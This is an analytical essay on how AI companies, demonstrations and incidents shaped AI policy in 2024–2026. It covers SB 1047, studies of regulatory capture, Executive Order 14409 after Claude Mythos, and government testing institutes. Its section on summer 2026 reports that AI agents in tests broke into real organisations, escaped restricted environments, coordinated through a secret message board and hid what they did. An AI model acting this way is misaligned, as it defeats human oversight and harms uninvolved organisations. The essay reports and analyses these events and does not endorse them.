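Anthropic's part in SB 1047 is one of the clearest cases of a company changing a frontier AI bill. In July 2024 the company wrote to Wiener, offering to support the bill if he amended it. Wiener announced amendments in August that met some of the company's requests:

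- Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed new state agency for frontier models, and the amendments removed it.
- It asked him to narrow the state's power to punish developers before any harm had happened. The amended bill largely confined penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk, although the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene earlier.
- It asked him to remove a duty on operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. That duty stayed in the bill.

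Anthropic appears to have influenced the amendments. The dates fit, much of the text matches what it proposed, and Wiener said that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other companies and researchers had objected to some of the same clauses, so Anthropic may not have been the only cause.

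Anthropic's letter was influential even though it contained little empirical evidence. The company argued mainly from its experience as a developer and from the view that safety practices were still too new for the government to prescribe in detail. Its offer of support probably mattered to Wiener at least as much as its reasoning, because most large AI companies opposed the bill or had serious doubts about it. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on whether the weaker enforcement would have left the public less safe, which nobody will find out because Newsom vetoed the bill.

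### How researchers have looked for capture

In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States for their paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems the government takes up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of information. Seven mentioned officials' tendency to defer to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

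These numbers measure what came to experts' minds, so a channel that worked well in secret could score poorly. The interviews also predate the California and New York laws. The interviews are most useful as a record of what people close to AI policy worried about in 2024.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026) looked for regulatory capture in news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and listed 27 "mechanisms" that enable it. These include lobbying, private meetings and the "revolving door" between government and industry, but also exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining in public that rules are unfair.

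The team then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

About half the articles also included an argument that the team saw as a justification for capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape were almost as common. Appeals to the national interest came third. These included warnings about losing an AI race, which resemble the AI nationalism that Leach found in the Senate.

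The total of 249 instances is less informative than it sounds, partly because the definition of capture is so broad. Many of the instances are alleged breaches of privacy, copyright, competition or labour law, which do not necessarily influence the people who write or enforce the law. Arguments against regulation can also count as capture, even though companies are entitled to make them and some may be correct.

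The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two members of the team read each article separately, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but another team might have reached a different final list.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. Reporters write about what is new and visible, and most lobbying is neither, so the low Reuters share doesn't mean that lobbying was rare during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

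A sample like this can show that a tactic exists and which arguments companies and officials make in public. Because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, it can't show how common a tactic is, and it also can't show whether the tactic changed a rule. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results are not evidence of cause and effect, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which needs support from other evidence.

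### Who cites what in public comments

Public comments allow a more direct test because researchers can count the evidence each group submits. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must generally publish a draft of a binding rule, invite comments and consider them before finalizing it. Agencies also issue requests for information, which may never lead to a rule.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies keep on each proposed rule or request. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The team removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664.

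A language model then extracted the citations, and the team checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into four types. Of about 26,500 citations, 54% were to websites (including news sites and company blogs), 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

To compare groups fairly, Tran and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length. A comment twice as long typically has about 2.4 times as many citations. The model also accounts for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations than others.

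In a comment of typical length, a company cited about four sources and a university cited nearly ten. The table gives each group's citations as a ratio to those of companies, which are set at 1. A dagger marks a ratio that the study could not reliably distinguish from 1.

| Type of commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
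| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† | 1.52† |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† | 1.63† |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Some of these estimates are rough. Government bodies' true ratio for research articles could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14. The paper's text also gives universities' ratio for research as 7.84, slightly below the figure in its chart. The overall pattern is still clear. Universities mainly cite more research, civil society organisations cite more evidence of every kind, and companies cite the least.

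Trade associations complicate the comparison between industry and everyone else. They often represent companies that also submit their own evidence, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, counting the two separately understates how much evidence industry as a whole gives an agency.

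### Do comments give companies an information advantage?

The study partly tested "information capture", an idea the legal scholar Wendy Wagner proposed in 2010. Wagner argued that well-resourced groups gain an advantage by submitting so much technical material that agencies and rival groups cannot keep up. If this were happening in AI, companies might be expected to submit more technical evidence than other groups, and more of it from their own researchers.

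Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture. Companies cited less research, and they were not reliably more likely than other groups to cite their own work. The conclusion is limited to comments because Tran and colleagues believe that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. For testimony they rely on Leach, whose list of witnesses is more mixed than they describe.

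However, this test doesn't fully address Wagner's theory, which is about the total volume of material, because the main model compares comments of equal length. A company could cite fewer sources per page and still overwhelm an agency by sending more pages. Raw totals partly address this, at least for research. In the study's count, companies cited 748 research works, compared with 1,302 for civil society organisations and 1,146 for universities.

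Counting citations also misses some of the most important things that companies know. A developer may describe an unpublished safety test, the cost of complying with a rule or a problem that its customers reported. The study would count these as no evidence because they have no citation. An agency may find such information more useful than a published paper, but it has fewer ways to check it. Companies' low citation rate could therefore mean that they rely on unsupported assertions or on private knowledge. These explanations would have very different implications for regulatory capture, and the data cannot distinguish them.

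Organisations of every type commonly cited themselves, by linking to their own website or to research by someone who works there. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of them, or about 5%, produced 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations. This group consisted of 13 civil society organisations, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

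It is often sensible for an organisation to cite its own work, since one that has spent years testing models may have the best data available. But an agency that hears from the same few organisations across many dockets could mistake their repeated evidence for wide agreement. On these figures, that risk comes more from particular organisations than from industry as a whole.

Universities cited their own research most often. It made up about 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for companies. This contradicts a sentence in the paper's discussion, which says that business commenters most often refer to their own research. When companies did cite their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. That result rests on only 117 company self-citations, and the authors present it as a lead for further study.

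### Preprints and a mistaken comparison

Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles (41.9%). The raw share ranged from 26% for trade associations and coalitions to 51% for civil society organisations. But in a model adjusted for comment length and differences between individual organisations, no type of commenter was reliably more likely to cite preprints than another.

Preprints can be sound research, and 401 of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, report an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints eventually do. Much of the difference may be because many of the preprints in the comments were recent. But an agency has to decide on the evidence it has at the time, and more than two-fifths of the research that commenters cited had not yet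 been through peer review.

Tran and colleagues say their figure closely matches one from Suh and Byrne (2025), whom they cite for the finding that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. This comparison is probably wrong. A closely related paper, Suh, Bang and Han's *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), reports very similar numbers, but for academic articles. Suh, Bang and Han searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for the words "AI" and "policy", and state that they did not focus on official policy documents or government publications.

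The share of the articles that cited at least one preprint on arXiv, the main server for AI preprints, rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 37.8% in 2024 in the United States, and from 4.8% to 38.4% in Europe. An article with one preprint among 80 references counts in full towards these percentages, whereas the 41.9% for public comments is a share of individual citations. The figures would not be comparable even if both came from government documents, so their similarity is a coincidence and gives no reason to think that 40% of the research behind AI laws is unreviewed.

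### Advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, while an "honest broker" uses it to keep a range of options open. They describe companies as issue advocates because companies cite little outside evidence, and civil society organisations as honest brokers because those organisations cite many kinds.

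The number of sources cited is a poor guide to whether the evidence widened or narrowed the choice of policies, because a campaign group can cite a study, a statute, a government report and a news story in support of one demand. The paper describes civil society organisations as "drawing on whatever sources support their position". The study did not record which policies a comment favoured, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so it cannot show which effect the evidence had.

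They state three further limits. They did not examine how commenters used each citation, so a paper counts the same whether a commenter attacked it or relied on it. They do not know what was on the websites, the largest category of source. And they could not measure the effect on regulators, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. The dockets also cover AI in general, so the results may not hold for the smaller number of dockets about frontier models.

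### What agencies do with comments

Agencies have a legal reason to take comments seriously, or at least to appear to. Courts have long required them to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and an agency that ignores a serious objection gives opponents grounds to challenge the rule in court. In 2015 the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. Levin (2025) traces this development in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*.

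*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised groups sent very long ones that seemed designed for "packing the record" in case of a later lawsuit. Some of the evidence in a comment may therefore be meant for a judge, and the commenter may not expect to persuade the agency.

Studies of rules outside AI suggest that comments sometimes change the text, but mostly in small ways. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Agencies made a change more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer wording, but much less often when it asked for a different policy. They gave their most detailed replies to objections to a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed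 the policy in response.

A comment's quality may also matter more than its author's power, at least for getting a response. Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) examines comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, on rules it proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to others, but it was more responsive to better comments. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, but an agency can cite a comment to reject it.

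According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

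This complicates using citations to trace influence on AI rules. A final rule that cites OpenAI or Google many times may look like the work of those companies when the agency was explaining why it disagreed with them. The remaining third of citations came with a change, but another commenter or the agency's own staff may have wanted the same one. Many AI dockets so far can't be studied this way because the agency asked for information and never wrote a binding rule that a comment could have changed.

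## Did demonstrations and incidents change policy in 2026?

A company's capability demonstration seems to have prompted Executive Order 14409, and industry lobbying then seems to have weakened one part of it. A president can sign an executive order without a hearing or a comment period, so the best evidence of how this one came about is its text, a leaked draft and press reports, many of which rely on anonymous sources. The hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed later in the year caused real harm but are harder to connect to any change in policy.

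### From the Mythos announcement to the signing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

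Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said it was in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities.

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, met companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and other advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a possible order on models that could create security vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*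 (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would release these models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, so the comparison implied that the government might be able to block a model's release.

The draft that reached Trump two weeks later contained no such power. He was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives beside him, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. On 2 June he signed a revised version in private.

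The signed text on the White House website sets up a voluntary framework. A developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using the classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The order also directs agencies to strengthen their defences and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

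### Would there have been an order without Mythos?

The order does not name Mythos. Its opening refers only to AI capabilities that "introduce new national security considerations", and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. Reporters, however, linked the order to Mythos. Fortune (2026) wrote that the order came under consideration after Mythos appeared, and Axios described a White House "scrambling to understand" the model's hacking abilities.

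Hassett came closest to confirming this on the record. Bloomberg's reporter, not Hassett, named Mythos, but Hassett spoke of future AIs that "also potentially create vulnerabilities", which suggests he had an existing model in mind.

The administration's earlier behaviour also makes Mythos a plausible cause. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Earlier in 2026, his administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Officials who disliked AI safety rules and were in a dispute with Anthropic had little reason to act on its warning unless they found it credible.

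The Treasury's role in the order also suggests that the new models prompted it. The order puts the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse, although the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies usually lead such work. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise the Treasury had. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, offers a likely explanation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed colleagues to take Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seriously. Politico reported that Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. The Treasury's role makes sense if Bessent's reaction to the new models drove the order, but would be harder to explain if the order had simply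 grown out of Cairncross's existing plans.

Those plans are the main evidence against Mythos as the cause. One of Axios's anonymous sources said that an AI security framework was in the works before Anthropic's announcement. In early February, two months before the announcement, Cairncross told an industry conference that his office was developing such a framework, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). His office also reportedly led much of the drafting of the order, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government*, a guide to the agencies involved.

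However, the framework and the order appear to be different policies. Axios's sources described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. The order contains no such plan and deals mainly with unreleased models. On the day of the cancelled signing, a source told Axios that Cairncross's office was working on AI security initiatives besides the order. The administration would therefore probably have produced some AI security policy in 2026 without Mythos, but probably not this order.

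The order also resembles Anthropic's response to Mythos in giving selected partners early access to powerful models so that they can fix flaws before others exploit them. This suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because security researchers have long given software makers time to fix a flaw before publicising it. The order identifies powerful models by their cyber abilities, whereas the state laws use compute.

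The evidence that Mythos affected policy is strongest for the order's timing. Hassett spoke 29 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Trump signed the order 56 days after it. Cairncross had given no completion date for his framework in February, and Bessent reportedly complained about speed. But by early May officials were also discussing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos, GPT-5.5 might have prompted a similar order a few weeks or months later.

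### What the lobbying changed

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, but Trump still listened to him. Between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, Trump spoke to Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios. Frazier reports that Sacks told the president that AI companies were already working with the government before releasing models, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, and that the order might slow American companies when their lead over China was narrow. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, adds that Sacks feared a voluntary review would become mandatory.

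In making these arguments, no one disputed what Anthropic said Mythos could do. Sacks used the company's handling of the model as evidence that an order was unnecessary, while Bessent treated the model's abilities as a reason for one. They apparently disagreed about what the government should do with the evidence, and better evidence about the model might not have settled that disagreement.

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. This echoes Sacks, but one of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo also mentions reports that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony. The calls may have given Trump a reason to do what he already preferred.

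But OpenAI supported the order, according to a source who spoke to Semafor, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to Trump urging him to sign it.

The May draft leaked, so it can be compared with the order signed after the cancellation. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the standards agency is now consulted through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the signed order "practically the same document" as the draft.

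The shorter window is the best-supported effect of the lobbying. The two texts differ on this point, the dates fit, and a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said that Sacks had secured the change. Sacks did not get everything the industry wanted, since some companies had pushed for 14 days. The change also had a possible justification unrelated to China. Another source had told Axios that a 90-day review might stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

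The same report says that Sacks kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for a clause stating that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the framework in the leaked May draft was already voluntary, and the draft contained the same clause word for word, so the cancelled signing cannot have produced either feature. Sacks may have won these arguments before 21 May or prevented opponents from reopening them afterwards. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly also favoured a voluntary approach, so he may have had help.

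If the administration ever seriously considered compulsory approval, it dropped the idea between Hassett's remarks on 6 May and the draft of 21 May. Hassett may have been speaking loosely, since he said only that officials were "studying, possibly" an order. The clause only prevents agencies from using this section of the order as authority for licensing, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) therefore overstates the clause's effect when it says the clause "explicitly forbids" an "FDA for AI" approach.

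### Who could check the demonstration?

Before Trump signed the order, outsiders could check only part of what Anthropic had announced. The company published technical details for some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company has not changed them, but until then the hash does not help anyone judge whether a flaw is real or serious. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days, but that deadline fell in early July, a month after the signing.

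The partners could try the model, but they depended on Anthropic for access. Holding back a new model costs money, but the warning also advertised it. After using up their free credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute carried out the most useful independent test of Claude Mythos Preview. It had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and could compare the results with those of similar tests it had run on earlier models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", at a time when cyber capabilities were already improving quickly.

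According to a 2026 summary of the evaluation, Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In mid-May the institute reported that a newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

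These results confirmed that Mythos was unusually capable under favourable conditions. The Decoder notes that the model could take over a simulated network that was "small, weakly defended and vulnerable". The tests provide less evidence about attacks on a well-defended bank.

Software maintainers reported widely varying results from Mythos. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reported that Mythos had found a single flaw in curl and called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", though he did not have direct access to the model. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos helped Mozilla find more than 270 flaws in the Firefox browser, although Mozilla said that elite human researchers could have found them all. Firefox is much larger than curl, so both results may be accurate.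 In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a professional security tester similarly called the curl result real but not decisive.

Other researchers tested whether Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic implied. According to The Decoder, two studies found that even small, openly available models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had published. One study came from the security company Aisle. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, cites Aisle's results in calling for greater transparency. The studies suggest that some of the danger already existed outside the largest AI companies. They do not show that the small models were as good as Mythos, because reproducing a published result is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a large program.

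That finding supports the order's measures for fixing software quickly more than its reviews of unreleased frontier models. If cheap public models can help attackers, quick fixes are useful whatever happens to the next frontier model, and many attackers would not need the models under review. The order cites none of these tests, so its text doesn't show whether officials considered this difference.

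### The hacking incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July, seven weeks after the signing, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while undergoing a test of their abilities. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Hugging Face described an autonomous system that carried out "many thousands of individual actions", according to Scientific American. Fortune (2026), drawing on the company's later account, reported that OpenAI did not learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened. The incident is harder to dismiss as marketing than Mythos because the victim found the evidence and the episode embarrassed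 the developer.

More disclosures followed:

- On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.
- In August Meta said that one of its models, told to hack a fictitious company, had instead broken into a real one whose website used the same name, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
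- On 26 August OpenAI revealed that agents had also broken into its own systems and in some cases had tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).
- Google later confirmed that Gemini had breached three companies during tests in May, before Trump signed the order. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in, as Willison (2026) noted.

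The incidents are less independent than their number suggests, because one contractor, Irregular, helped run the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models breached a total of seven organisations. Meta said Irregular had mistakenly given its model access to the internet, and Anthropic blamed the same error for its three cases. The incidents show that capable models can do real damage when a test goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that models will break out of a properly isolated system or attack someone without being told to hack anything.

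That contractor's error does not fully explain the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reported that some agents had escaped restricted test environments and worked together. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents coordinated the attack through a secret message board. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so outsiders still relied largely on OpenAI's account of what happened before and after.

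### Which officials named an incident?

Reporters often linked these events to policy, but officials did so less often. The table separates the reasons officials gave from the links reporters drew.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Reason the official gave | Connection in press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Hassett discusses a possible order | Future models that create vulnerabilities | Mythos |
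| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | "New national security considerations" | Mythos |
| 23 July | House members unveil a "kill switch" bill | Preventing "catastrophic harm" | Hugging Face breach |
| 4 August | Cairncross rejects a "regulatory regime" | Rules would harm industry and soon be obsolete | Hugging Face breach |
| 15 September | Two senators seek a vote on their AI bill | "Rogue AI agent swarms" hacking websites and systems | Warnings from AI company employees |
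| 30 September | Senator Hawley calls for developer liability | Growing number of AI-related cyber incidents | Hugging Face breach |
| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | Keeping America's lead and protecting Americans' interests | His meeting with AI executives |

The breach OpenAI disclosed probably affected how much attention the House bill received more than it affected the bill's contents. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled it two days after the disclosure, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented it as a response to the breach. But two days is very little time to write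 a bill and find a sponsor from the other party, and California's SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

The White House did not change its approach that summer. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Cairncross told a security conference that regulation would "strangle growth" and become obsolete within 48 hours. He described the order as a way for government and industry to respond together "when there is a breach", but in the remarks quoted in CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), the reporter, not Cairncross, brought up Hugging Face.

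Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made the clearest official use of the incidents as evidence. On 15 September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, S. 2938, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do and that industry-led evaluations were "not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The senators had introduced the bill in September 2025, before the incidents, so the incidents could not have prompted it, but they were part of the case for a vote.

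Other events may have mattered just as much. Solender connects the wave of proposals that month to current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees who had recently said publicly that they feared AI could threaten human existence.

Political opposition had more influence on policy than either demonstrations or incidents. The day before the senators' letter became public, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He dismissed "all other things bad" about AI in the same sentence but did not mention the breaches. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition made consensus hard to reach.

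Hawley tried a narrower proposal after chairing a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, at which, he said, Sam Altman had declined to testify. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes Hawley's view of liability: "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill, which he introduced with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

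This is the best evidence that the incidents affected the content of a proposal. The June order told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but a developer whose model breaks in during a test may not have intended any crime. The senators' bill addresses that case, and Hawley cited the incidents as his reason. It was only a bill, though, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that his position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

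Trump chose voluntary measures instead. During the week of the hearing, he hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed an accord under which, in effect, the industry would police itself. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

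The choice of an intelligence chief would be consistent with a response to hacking, but Trump said the purposes were to coordinate federal efforts, keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests. He had called the dangers a hoax only 20 days earlier. The incidents may have contributed to the change, but so may the employees' warnings, his meeting with the executives, or growing hostility to AI among voters, including Republicans, a month before the midterm elections.

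## What do government testing institutes contribute, and who sees their results?

Officials learned about Mythos and the summer's hacking incidents largely from the companies involved. A government testing institute can check what companies say by running its own tests, as the UK institute did with Mythos. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it went by CAISI for most of 2026.

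### Which harms the institutes cover

The governments changed the mandates along with the names. In the table, the British wording comes from government press releases, and the American wording comes from the Department of Commerce (2023) and its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Remit in 2023 | Risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI | "AI safety and trust", including emerging risks, "known impacts" and ways to authenticate AI-generated content |
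| Remit in 2025 | Serious risks with security implications; it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | A focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| What entered | More emphasis on crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse | Foreign AI systems, including backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| What left | Bias | Authenticating AI content, and the general reference to known impacts |

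The British change was the smaller of the two. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would stay the same, and the institute still studies whether people could lose control of AI.

The American institute's purpose changed more. Its 2024 strategy rested on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. A year later Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He also gave CAISI jobs that have little to do with preventing harm, such as assessing international competition in AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. CAISI therefore tests American companies' models and defends those companies' interests overseas.

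The word "demonstrable" favours harms that a tester can show today, like a model writing working attack code, over those a tester can hardly demonstrate, like people losing control of a future model. Still, the phrase "such as" leaves CAISI room to study other risks, and the 2023 announcement named so few specific harms that the new list may not be much narrower in practice.

### How a government evaluation comes about

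CAISI normally evaluates American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements in May 2026.

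NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how developers give CAISI access to models before release, often with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would block. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The results inform officials, and developers can use them to improve their products.

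The developer controls much of what CAISI can learn. The developer decides whether to sign an agreement, which version of a model to hand over and when, and whether to remove the safeguards for testing. NIST says developers "frequently" remove them, so presumably some tests are run with safeguards in place. If the developer changes the model after the tests, the results may not describe the version the public gets.

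Outsiders know little about the terms of these agreements. Even the announcement of the three newest ones disappeared from a government website within days, and officials did not immediately explain why, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

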